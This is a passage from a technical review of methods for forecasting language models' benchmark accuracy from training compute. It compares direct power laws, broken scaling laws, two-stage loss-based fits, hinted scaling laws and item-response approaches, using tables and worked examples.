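The method first corrects accuracy for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

Q is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For most of the benchmarks with options, the team estimated chance level from ten tiny models instead of counting options, which gave 29% for ARC-Easy. The law is then

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. A plain power law for accuracy itself would flatten steadily from the start, but scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag speed up before they slow down. Solving the formula for Q gives an S-shaped curve:

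Q = exp(−A/C^α)

This curve is steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 37%, when plotted against the logarithm of compute, whereas a logistic sigmoid is steepest halfway up. ByteDance's method for groups of questions, described earlier, uses the same curve with an adjustable ceiling.

Taking logarithms again gives a straight line, which ordinary least squares can fit:

log(−log Q) = log A − α log C

Small fluctuations near chance change the left-hand side a lot, so the team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

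For ARC-Challenge, the paper's table of constants lists A as 0.83 and α as 9.48, which would give every model a perfect score. The columns make sense if they actually contain e^(−α) and log A. Then α is 0.1863 and A is about 13,100. With a chance level of 21.5%, the curve is as follows:

| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q | Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.46 | 0.09 | 28% |
| 10^21 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 37% |
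| 10^22 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 49% |
| 3.8 × 10^22 (largest run) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10^23 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 61% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.65. These constants come from a fit to all the runs, so only the last row is an extrapolation.

OpenAI used a similar law for GPT-4 in 2023. The company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

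### Other ratios and repeated attempts

For models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues adapt the formula for L(N, D):

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The Apple researchers leave out the floor E because they assume that a model with unlimited size and data would answer every question correctly. For ARC-Challenge, the published constants are A = 19,299, α = 0.46, B = 1,486 and β = 0.3075. With 10^22 FLOPs, a developer could train a 9.1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter or a 3.2-billion-parameter model on 160. The formula predicts 50% accuracy for the larger model and 45% for the smaller, overtrained one.

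To test this version, the team held out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run at the highest ratio. The average error over all benchmarks was 1.8 points on the held-out runs and 0.9 points on the runs used for the fit.

Another extension covers programming tests in which a model gets k attempts at each problem and needs only one to work. It adds terms for the logarithm of k and for the interaction between log k and compute. On HumanEval, the average error was 2.8 points for runs with more compute or more attempts than those in the fit.

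### The broken neural scaling law

The team compared its law with a more flexible formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). On a log-log plot, a broken law consists of several straight segments, each a power law, joined by smooth bends called breaks. With one break, it is

accuracy = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the level that accuracy approaches at very high compute, and b sets the vertical scale. The slope of the first segment depends on c₀, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes at the break. The break is at compute d, and a larger f makes it more gradual. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve of one variable, so a close fit by itself is weak evidence that the formula will extrapolate.

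To test forecasting, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the laws to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also tried a version of their power law with an adjustable ceiling, which adds a constant to the right-hand side. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Power law | Power law with ceiling | Broken law |
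|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

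These forecasts are useful, since predicting no improvement over the largest run in the fit would have missed by roughly 6 points on ARC-Challenge and 19 on GSM8K. The simple power law and the broken law each did better on six benchmarks, but the simple law has the lower average error because its worst errors are smaller.

The version with a ceiling did best on average, although Krajewski and colleagues doubt two of its ceilings, 51% for WebQS and 78% for Winogrande. Its forecasts for those two benchmarks were still accurate to about a point, so this test apparently doesn't extrapolate far enough to reveal an implausible ceiling. Four of the ten held-out runs at 20 tokens per parameter used at most twice the cutoff compute.

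### Direct and two-stage forecasts

The team then compared both laws with two-stage fits, which first predict negative log-likelihood and then map it to accuracy with either a straight line or a sigmoid. The team describes the results as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the direct laws match the average of only five: the two ARC sets, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The two-stage averages presumably cover the same five.

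| Method | Typical fitting error (points) | Forecast error (points) | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken law | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, linear | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two stages, sigmoid | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The paper states that the two-stage fits often matched the known models better but forecast worse. Its example is ARC-Challenge, where the sigmoid version fits the smaller models more closely than the broken law does but misses the larger ones. On average, though, both two-stage methods in the table have larger fitting errors than either direct law. The pattern is clearest between the two direct laws, where the broken law fits more closely than the simple one but forecasts worse.

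The published ARC-Challenge constants show how this can happen. When the two direct laws are fitted to all the runs, their predictions for the largest run are within a point of each other. At 10^24 FLOPs, the simple law predicts 72% and the broken law predicts 59%, its ceiling. On GSM8K, the broken law's ceiling is 152%. For most benchmarks, the fitted break lies at several times the compute of the largest run, so the data cover only the start of the bend. The broken law's extra constants help it fit small irregularities in the known scores, but those scores barely constrain its predictions at higher compute.

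A two-stage fit has the same weakness, and any error in the forecast loss is also scaled by the slope of the link function. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-stage forecasts to this compounding of errors. That is plausible, but readers can't check it because the paper doesn't report each stage's error separately. On these five benchmarks, a sigmoid from any of the losses they tried matched accuracy to within 2 points, so the error more likely comes from the loss forecast or from the link's shape beyond the smaller models.

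The linear version had a further handicap. If the first stage is L(C) = A/C^α + E, putting it into a straight line a + bL gives

accuracy = (a + bE) + bA/C^α

This is the plain power law the team had already rejected because it can't produce an S-shape. Its poor result is therefore evidence against a straight-line link over this range, not against using loss.

The sigmoid version was a fairer comparison, but it did much worse than the OLMo 2 results would suggest. Its average error was 4.7 points when extrapolating by a factor of at most 6.7, while Bhagia and colleagues had an average error of 5.1 points on four of the same five benchmarks when extrapolating by a factor of about 80. A better two-stage baseline might have come closer to the direct fit.

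The team also repeated the comparison with lower cutoffs, down to 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, more than 600 times below the largest run. The direct laws generally remained more reliable than the two-stage fits, which is the best evidence that the result isn't specific to short extrapolations. But direct forecasts became brittle below a minimum scale that differed between benchmarks. The next section covers a direct fit that fails because small models score near zero.

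### Why the OLMo 2 team preferred two stages

Bhagia and colleagues merged the two formulas from their own method into one. Rearranged like the earlier sigmoids, it is

accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))

The expression inside the exponential no longer has to equal any measured loss. The team fitted the formula's seven constants to the final scores of the sixteen ladder models.

This single step did worse than two stages on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve didn't change with model size, so the fit had clearly failed. The single step was not worse on the other four benchmarks, so the case against it depends on how much worse it did on these four.

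The paper is inconsistent on that point. Its main text gives an average error of more than 30 points for both targets, which would total more than 240 points across the eight benchmarks for the 7B model. The four benchmarks on which the single step was no worse contribute at most about 15 points, so the other four would have to be off by an average of 56. That is barely possible, because even a forecast of 100% on MMLU would miss by only 51. The average is probably wrong or refers to a different version of the test.

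### Differences between the two tests

| | Apple | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the direct formula | 2, plus a chance level set in advance | 7 |
| Runs available for the direct fit | 40 | 16 |
| Data for the two-stage link | Apparently final models only | About 1,400 checkpoints |
| Tokens per parameter, fitted models | About 20 | 20 to 200 |
| Tokens per parameter, targets | About 20 | About 570 (7B) and 380 (13B) |
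| Compute of target relative to largest fitted run | Up to 6.7 times | About 80 and 200 times |
| Compute of all fitted runs relative to target | 88% of the largest | 3.2% and 1.3% |

Almost every difference between the two studies favors the method that won in each. Apple fit two constants to up to 40 closely spaced runs, while the OLMo 2 formula had barely two runs per constant. For its two-stage method, the OLMo 2 team could also fit the link from loss to accuracy on intermediate checkpoints, which a direct fit can't easily use.

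The last row of the table comes from adding up the team's list of runs. A developer wouldn't need 40 runs to fit two constants, but the Apple result doesn't show how well the law works with a ladder that uses 1% of the target's compute.

The single formulas tried in DataDecide also failed badly over a much shorter extrapolation distance, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the OLMo 2 failure. Poorly determined constants better explain both failures.

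Other comparisons are inconclusive. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted both kinds of law to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters. One law predicts the negative logarithm of the success rate directly from model size, training data and number of attempts. The other predicts loss first, then uses a sigmoid to convert it to the success rate. Both led to the advice to overtrain small models if they will get many attempts at each question. But the two laws predict different quantities, so their agreement doesn't show which kind forecasts better. Patel and colleagues forecast scores at 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints up to step 80,000. Typical errors were similar, at 5.9 points when they used general loss and 5.5 when they used compute.

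Together, the Apple and OLMo 2 results support using a simple direct law when a developer has many finished runs at the target's ratio and doesn't need to extrapolate far. They also show that merging two stages into one formula doesn't help if the formula keeps all the constants. Neither result shows that one stage is generally better than two, because the number of constants and the data available to fit them changed along with the number of stages.

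An experiment to decide this would apply both methods to the same ladder and targets. The direct law would be the four-constant version in N and D, and the two-stage method would run once with intermediate checkpoints and once without. The targets should use roughly 5, 50 and 500 times the compute of the largest ladder run, with some at D/N ratios inside the ladder's range and some far above it. The researchers should publish the forecasts before training the targets.

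A first step that needs less compute would be to fit the four-constant law to the sixteen OLMo 2 ladder models and forecast the existing 7B, 13B and 32B models. If its forecasts are more accurate than the two-stage ones, the seven-constant formula was the problem in the original test. If they are less accurate, intermediate checkpoints or the use of loss probably give the two-stage method an advantage when extrapolating that far.

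## Delphi and GSM8K: forecasting when small models score near zero

Before fitting accuracy to compute, Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that rule would remove nearly every small model in Delphi, an open ladder of models released in May 2026. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solve between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, so a developer who had trained only those models would have had almost no trend to extend. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOPs, solves 25.9%.

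### One recipe from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs

Delphi is a suite of 88 training runs from Marin, a project that develops language models in public. Will Held and the Marin community presented it in the post *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. Eighty-one are IsoFLOP runs, like those Meta used for Llama 3, and cover several model sizes at each of seven compute budgets. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) lists these budgets as ranging from 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 FLOPs. The other seven runs test the forecasts. Three use 10^21 FLOPs, three use 10^22, and one uses 10^23.

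All the runs use the same architecture, optimizer, and mix of web text, code and mathematical text. In every run, the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays level, and then falls to zero over the last 20%. Fixed rules set the peak learning rate according to scale.

The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. Some of the small runs are much further from the compute-optimal point, as an IsoFLOP curve requires. For example, one model trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOPs has 6.7 billion parameters but saw only 7 billion tokens.

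Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for a 6.7-billion-parameter run, the forecast was within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than training the largest model. That factor fits a comparison with the largest single run in the ladder rather than with all the runs combined. If the 81 runs are spread evenly over the seven budgets, the dozen or so at the top budget alone used about 4% of the largest model's compute.

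The 0.2% error is also smaller than the forecasts' usual error. *Meta Models* (2026), which tests ways of predicting the results of training runs, gives the Delphi team's mean error over all seven test runs as 0.0182 nats. For a loss of 2.5 nats, 0.2% is 0.005 nats. If both figures refer to the same loss, the error of the most widely quoted forecast was less than a third of the average.

Still, an average error of 0.0182 nats is small compared with the 0.149 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, fitted to the 81 small runs. A neural network that corrected that formula's errors had the lowest average error, 0.0093. But the network's error grew from about 0.005 at 10^21 FLOPs to 0.032 at 10^23, so it was least accurate on the run a developer would care about most.

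### A second stage fitted on other developers' models

Marin's registered forecast uses a general loss, but forecasting GSM8K takes a different first stage because Marin uses task loss as the middle step for benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, task loss is the log-probability of the answer options. On GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, where the model writes its own answer, it is the bits per byte the model assigns to a written solution.

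Below about 10^21 FLOPs, these measures keep improving on the Delphi benchmarks while accuracy stays near chance. The second stage still needs models whose accuracy has started to rise, so Marin fits its sigmoid on models outside the ladder. The models it evaluates alongside Delphi include Qwen 3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

The idea of combining many developers' models in one fit comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones. Meta had similarly added Llama 2 models to its ARC-Challenge fit, but those models were its own.

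Outside models provide data for the middle and top of the curve, where Delphi has none, but Delphi models may not follow the same curve. A model can lower its loss on GSM8K solutions by learning how their writers lay out a calculation, without getting better at choosing the right calculation.

Marin's model cards report the error of the loss forecast but no scores for its forecasts of MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford rebuilt the two-stage procedure for GSM8K and tested it on the Delphi models.

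### Two curves that agree where the data are

Before looking at that test, it helps to see why near-zero scores cause so much trouble. Suppose that 1% of answers are right by luck and that accuracy otherwise follows a sigmoid in x, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

Acc(x) = 0.01 + 0.99/(1 + e^(−s(x − x₀)))

Here, s sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. Curve A has s = 3 and a midpoint at 10^23 FLOPs. Curve B is half as steep and has its midpoint at 10^25 FLOPs.

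| Compute (FLOPs) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^20 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 10^21 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10^22 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| 10^23 | 50.5% | 5.7% |

A ladder that ends at 10^21 FLOPs can't distinguish these curves, although their forecasts for 10^23 differ by 45 points. Far below the midpoint, the sigmoid is close to e^(s(x − x₀)), so a steep curve with a nearby midpoint and a shallow curve with a distant one can both be tiny there. Only how fast those values grow would tell the curves apart, and the lucky answers obscure that growth.

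Sampling more answers per problem has limited benefit. Van Adrichem and colleagues drew 64 answers from each model for each of 256 problems, or 16,384 answers per model. At 10^20 FLOPs, a model would get about 2 more correct answers under curve A than the 164 expected from luck, and about 9 more under curve B. Both gains are smaller than the random variation in the 164, which is at least 13.

The forecasts erred in both directions, as one would expect if the data hardly constrain the curve. A sigmoid fitted to the accuracy of the three smallest Delphi models overestimated the larger models' accuracy. Fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOPs, it forecast the largest model's GSM8K score 13 points too low. Extending the fit to 10^22 FLOPs, a tenth of the target's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points.

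### The two-stage forecast on GSM8K

For the two-stage test, the team used one model at each of Delphi's ten original compute budgets and measured bits per byte on GSM8K's worked solutions. The team's measurements differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average. The first stage was a power law with a floor, like L(C) in the first section, and the second was a sigmoid from 0 to 100%.

The team first fitted both stages to the smaller Delphi models alone. The forecast was nearly flat at zero, and it missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 points, depending on how many models were fitted. Loss was still improving in the small models, but their results gave no indication of the loss at which accuracy would start to rise sharply. Two curves like A and B, drawn against loss instead of compute, would have matched the data equally well.

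The second version added the eleven outside models that Held had used. With these models, the sigmoid fitted well, but the first stage became the main problem. As the team held out more of the larger Delphi models, the power law's forecasts of bits per byte became poor, and so did the forecasts of accuracy.

The target's position on the curve makes this worse. As the section on OLMo 2 showed, the slope of the sigmoid is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is here the accuracy as a fraction. At p = 0.259, this product is 0.19, about three-quarters of its maximum, so the largest Delphi model is already on a steep part of the sigmoid even though it has only just risen from the floor.

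In an invented example, the sigmoid has a steepness k of 20 and the target has a loss of 0.6 bits per byte. A loss error of 5.2%, the average for the 7B OLMo 2 model, would then be 0.031 bits per byte and would move a forecast of 25.9% up by 14 points or down by 10.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that a developer at the frontier can't use this version of the method. It requires public base models (models trained only to continue text) that already score higher than the planned model, and none exist if the planned model will be the best in the world. A competitor's product may not help either, since measuring bits per byte on a fixed solution requires the model's token probabilities, not just its replies. The developer's own earlier models could provide some data points, as Llama 2 did for Meta, but only if they score above the floor.

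### Making the benchmark easier by degrees

*Hinted Scaling Laws* replaces the missing models with easier versions of the test. The hint level H controls how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three kinds of help.

In an invented problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, and the solver must find how many are left. The worked solution multiplies 6 by 12 to get 72 and then subtracts 50.

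- Truncation puts the first part of the solution in the prompt. At H = 0.5, the model would see roughly the multiplication and have to work out the rest.
- Masking shows the solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.5, half of the words are missing.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token of the answer.

For truncation and masking, the team removed the line with the final answer, so the model can't simply copy it. For logit mixing, it added the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible token before converting them to probabilities:

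mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

At H = 0 the small model writes the answer alone, and the teacher's influence on the answer grows with H. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its prompt included the worked solution and a request to solve the problem another way. It suits Delphi because both use Llama 3's tokenizer, so their scores are for the same list of tokens.

Accuracy rose smoothly with H in all three methods. With half of the words masked, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Truncation helped small models much less. Those trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12%, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer.

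### Why the type of hint matters

A hint can raise scores without providing any information for a forecast. As a control, the team considered a procedure that gives the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. If its unhinted accuracy is Acc₀, the result is

Acc(H) = H + (1 − H)·Acc₀

Two models that never solve a problem unaided both score exactly H, even if one is close to solving some. Anyone who knows the unhinted scores can calculate the hinted ones without running the test. The paper proves more generally that if hinted accuracy is a fixed function of unhinted accuracy and H, the best forecast from the hinted data is no better than the best forecast from the unhinted data.

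A useful hint must therefore separate models that all score zero without it. Masking can do this because a better model can reconstruct more of the missing text. Repeated attempts can also distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000. The team tested this by counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts worked. The resulting forecasts were generally better than those from unhinted scores, but worse than the average of the masking and truncation forecasts.

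### One law for scale and hints

The team then fitted a single formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels. In notation close to that of the earlier sections, with x again the base-10 logarithm of compute, it is

Acc(x, H) = max(F, b + a/(1 + e^(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))))

F is the minimum accuracy, which accounts for lucky answers, and accuracy stays at F until the sigmoid rises above it. The sigmoid's lower limit is b and its upper limit is b + a. β₁ measures the effect of a tenfold increase in compute and β₂ the effect of one unit of hint, so one unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. To forecast the real benchmark, the developer enters the target's compute and sets H to zero.

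The two invented curves show how hints help. Suppose a hint raises the accuracy of a 10^20 FLOP model to about 50%. With the same hint, a model with a tenth of the compute will score about 5% if the true steepness is 3, as in curve A, or about 18% if it is 1.5, as in curve B. Without hints, neither model's score could be distinguished from chance under either curve.

That fixes the steepness but not the midpoint, which the law derives from how accuracy changes with H. If the steepness is 3 and the hint adds 9 to the exponent, the hint has the same effect as three tenfold increases in compute. Removing it moves the midpoint from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOPs, the midpoint of curve A.

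The law depends on this exchange rate staying the same at every scale and hint level. If it does, points of equal accuracy should form parallel straight lines on a chart of compute and H. For logit mixing on Delphi, the lines were nearly straight and parallel above the floor, and the law fitted all the scores with an average error of 1.7 points. With masking, the lines became flatter among the smallest models.

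Some of the extrapolation can't be checked beforehand. The small models score near zero when H = 0, so their scores can't confirm that the last bit of hint is worth as much as the law assumes.

### Forecasting 25.9% from models near the floor

The main test used logit mixing and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the largest model's 25.9% accuracy. The team repeated the forecast with nine sets of fitted models, ranging from the smallest few to nearly the whole ladder.

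| Forecast of the 10^23 FLOP model | Models in the fit | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid in compute, no hints | Up to 10^20 FLOPs | 13, too low |
| Sigmoid in compute, no hints | Up to 10^22 FLOPs | 12, too low |
| Two stages, Delphi only | Several sets, one seed | 16 to 24, too low |
| Logit mixing | Up to 10^20 FLOPs | Within 3 |
| Logit mixing | Nine sets | 3.3 on average, 6.6 at most |
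| Logit mixing, one seed per budget | Nine sets | 10.2 on average |

The original ladder had one seed at each of the seven smallest budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained two more seeds at each of these budgets and three at each of two new budgets, then fitted the law to the averages. With only the original seeds, the mean error was three times as large, as the last row shows.

Averaging three independent seeds should reduce noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The new budgets may explain part of the remaining improvement, and a fit this far from its target can also respond disproportionately to noise. The result supports the earlier suspicion about OLMo 2 that random variation from a single seed can distort a forecast in a way that averaging checkpoints can't correct.

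Averaging over seeds was not enough on its own, since the unhinted forecasts in the first two rows also used averages and still missed by 12 or 13 points. The two-stage test used single seeds, so its errors are better compared with the 10.2-point error in the last row than with the 3-point error.

A miss of 3 points is also about as small as this test can measure. The score of 25.9% comes from 256 problems, so its standard error as an estimate of accuracy on similar problems is 2.7 points. There is also only one model at that scale.

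The simpler methods need no teacher, but their errors were larger. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking alone gave forecasts well below the actual score and truncation gave forecasts well above it. Their average did well on Delphi, though partly because the two errors offset each other.

The biggest reservation is that the team made these forecasts after Marin had released the largest model, and tried several kinds of hint on that model. Delphi is also the only ladder of pretrained models in the study, though the team applied hints to families of post-trained models too. A stronger test would be to make a forecast with logit mixing and register it before the target model is trained, as Marin did for loss.

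### What a developer needs in order to give hints

Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K includes these solutions, but many benchmarks provide only final answers. For the harder benchmarks in the study, the team had strong existing models write the solutions. Human experts would have to write them for problems that no current model can solve.

Logit mixing also requires a teacher with the same tokenizer as the ladder. The teacher has to be better at the benchmark than the small models, but it needn't be as good as the planned model, and putting the solution in its prompt can make up for a lack of ability. A frontier developer can meet this requirement much more easily than it can find outside models that are already better than the target.

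But mixing can produce misleading scores. At moderate and high values of H, the teacher did better without any influence from the evaluated Delphi model. A very weak model with nearly uniform predictions interferes less with the teacher than a stronger model that puts high probability on a wrong token, so the weaker model could get a higher hinted score. The law, however, assumes that more compute always helps.

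The evaluation also takes noticeable compute. For each seed, the team sampled 32 answers to each of 256 problems at each of 29 hint levels, almost 240,000 answers in all. At 200 tokens per answer and two operations per parameter per token, the 8-billion-parameter teacher would use about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to generate them. That is a quarter of the compute needed to train the smallest Delphi model, but negligible next to the target's training compute.

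### When the recipe changes

Hints help predict accuracy from scale, but the prediction still assumes that the target model will follow the trend of the small models. That assumption is reasonable for Delphi because every run uses the same recipe. A developer who improves the recipe has to fit the trend again.

Marin's later work shows how large the shift can be. In 2026 it trained a mixture-of-experts model with the same 10^23 FLOPs as the largest Delphi model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, estimates that the Delphi recipe would in theory need about 6.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. A forecast from the Delphi curve would therefore have been too pessimistic by about 0.8 orders of magnitude of compute. The new model's loss was within 1% of its own registered forecast, so the trend was still predictable once Marin accounted for the new recipe.

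Marin's next large model changed even more. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. Counting only active parameters, the 6ND formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi run. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a different optimizer for most of the parameters and a different learning-rate schedule. The run also included changes to the data mix and two increases in context length. A ladder of short, uniform runs can't capture the effect of such changes unless it includes them.

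The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's published losses may reflect the same problem. Extending the earlier trend over time would have produced a forecast of loss that was much too high. Part of the acceleration could come from more compute, which a first stage would have taken into account. To the extent that it comes from better training recipes, a curve fitted to the older models would have mispredicted their successors' loss even if given the exact compute used to train them.

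## Replacing the average loss: token-level, item-level and proxy measures

Most of the forecasts so far describe each model by its average loss on web text or on the correct answers to a benchmark. Several research groups have objected that an average discards information a forecast could use. They have tried replacing the average with the losses on individual tokens, a separate curve for each question, or scores on worked solutions.

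### Equal loss, different accuracy

Suppose the worked solution to a mathematics problem is ten tokens long. Eight tokens are routine wording, and two are numbers the model has to calculate. The table gives losses in bits for two invented models.

| Model | Loss on each routine token | Loss on each number | Average loss | Chance of getting both numbers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
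| B | 0.125 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6% |

If the final answer depends only on the two numbers, model A solves the problem in half of its attempts and model B in about one in 16. ByteDance grouped questions, as described earlier, to address a similar difficulty that arises when losses differ between questions.

The average hides this difference only because the two models' losses are split differently between routine words and numbers. When all the models in a ladder share one recipe, both losses may fall in a fixed pattern as the models grow, in which case the average determines both. The objection to using the average is stronger when models differ in training data, for example if only model A had seen much mathematics.

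### Forecasting from token losses and past scores

Hu and colleagues built a neural network, NeuNeu, that forecasts a model's later benchmark scores from the early part of its training. It has two inputs:

- the probability that the latest checkpoint assigns to each token in a 256,000-token stretch of web text
- the model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, with the amount of training between them

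The network outputs a range of possible accuracies, and the middle value serves as the forecast. The team trained it on 144 runs from DataDecide, which cover 24 datasets and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They gave it the accuracies from the first 20% of new runs and compared its forecasts with the remaining 80%. The new runs included models trained on C4, which the team had kept out of the network's training data, and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

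NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks is 2.0 points, 44% lower than that of logistic curves. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reported a reduction of just under 40%.

These forecasts predict later points in the same run, even when the model is much larger than those in the training data. The developer must complete a fifth of the target model's training to get a forecast, which takes a much larger share of the compute than the OLMo 2 ladder needed. The forecast then extrapolates by at most a factor of five. NeuNeu is better suited to deciding which of several unfinished runs to continue. Given the first 20% of two runs, it picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

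It also estimates the uncertainty of each forecast, unlike most of the methods in earlier sections. The range from its 10th to its 90th percentile should contain 80% of the actual scores, and it contained 77.6%, up from 74.9% in the first version. That is an average, so the ranges could still be too narrow for some tasks and too wide for others.

The comparison between NeuNeu and logistic curves is hard to interpret because the two methods get different information. The logistic curve gets the true average loss at the later checkpoint, which a developer wouldn't know yet, but it doesn't get the run's early scores, which NeuNeu uses. Hu and colleagues also fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 different datasets. The relationship between general loss and accuracy varies with the training data, so a shared curve should do badly for some of those datasets. A fairer baseline would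 be a curve fitted to one recipe and adjusted to match the first 20% of the run. Hu and colleagues did test an existing network for extending learning curves, which also uses the early scores, and its errors were much higher than NeuNeu's.

Token losses contributed little to the improvement. A version of the network that used only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and token losses accounted for the remaining 0.16 points or so. But past accuracies may already reflect much of what token losses would add, so this comparison isn't a clean test of the objection to averages.

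The January version contains a cleaner comparison, between the logistic curves and a small network that uses only the change in the distribution of token probabilities, without any accuracies. Both have access to losses at the later checkpoint. Over ten common benchmarks, the network's average error was 3.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the logistic curves. The network did much worse than the curves on BoolQ, and without that benchmark the averages are 2.2 and 2.9. The distribution of losses on web text therefore seems to contain some useful information that the average loss lacks, but not much.

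### A curve for each question

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses one set of answers to estimate both the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to forecasting. The two-parameter formula for the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, d, sets how quickly the probability rises as ability increases. The forecast score is the average of this probability over all the questions.

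The average can have a different shape from a single sigmoid. Suppose d is 2 for every question. On a mixed test, half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, while on a uniform test every question has a difficulty of 0. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on both tests. A model with an ability of 1 scores 56% on the mixed test and 88% on the uniform one. The mixed test's curve has a plateau in the middle, which a single sigmoid can't reproduce.

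Truong and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ = a·log C + b

This approach still calculates the score in two steps, from compute to ability and from ability to score, although they write that it avoids the two-step fit, in which the sigmoid is sensitive to its starting values. In a conventional two-stage forecast, the developer has to fit seven constants for each combination of dataset and benchmark, three for the loss and four for the sigmoid. Here the developer has to fit only a and b, because the constants for the questions come from models trained on other datasets.

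That saving depends on assuming that questions have the same relative difficulty for every model. Training on a dataset with a lot of chemistry could make the chemistry questions in a science test easier for a model without helping it on the others, and a single ability score can't represent that.

The team tested the method on DataDecide, using the models trained on five datasets to calibrate the questions. They then estimated the abilities of models trained on the other 20 datasets from only 50 questions per benchmark. The method performed best when they scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the right option, instead of marking it right or wrong. They extrapolated to models with a billion parameters and checked whether the forecasts ranked the datasets correctly by accuracy.

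The baseline was a two-stage fit that predicted the same probability. Item response forecasts ranked datasets about as well as the baseline on the two ARC benchmarks and MMLU, and better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. The item response forecasts showed no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or Winogrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination, so that each one provides little information about ability. They also call HellaSwag extremely noisy, which is hard to reconcile with *Signal and Noise*, where HellaSwag accuracy had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than ARC-Challenge accuracy. The limit of 50 questions may be a bigger problem, since HellaSwag has about 10,000.

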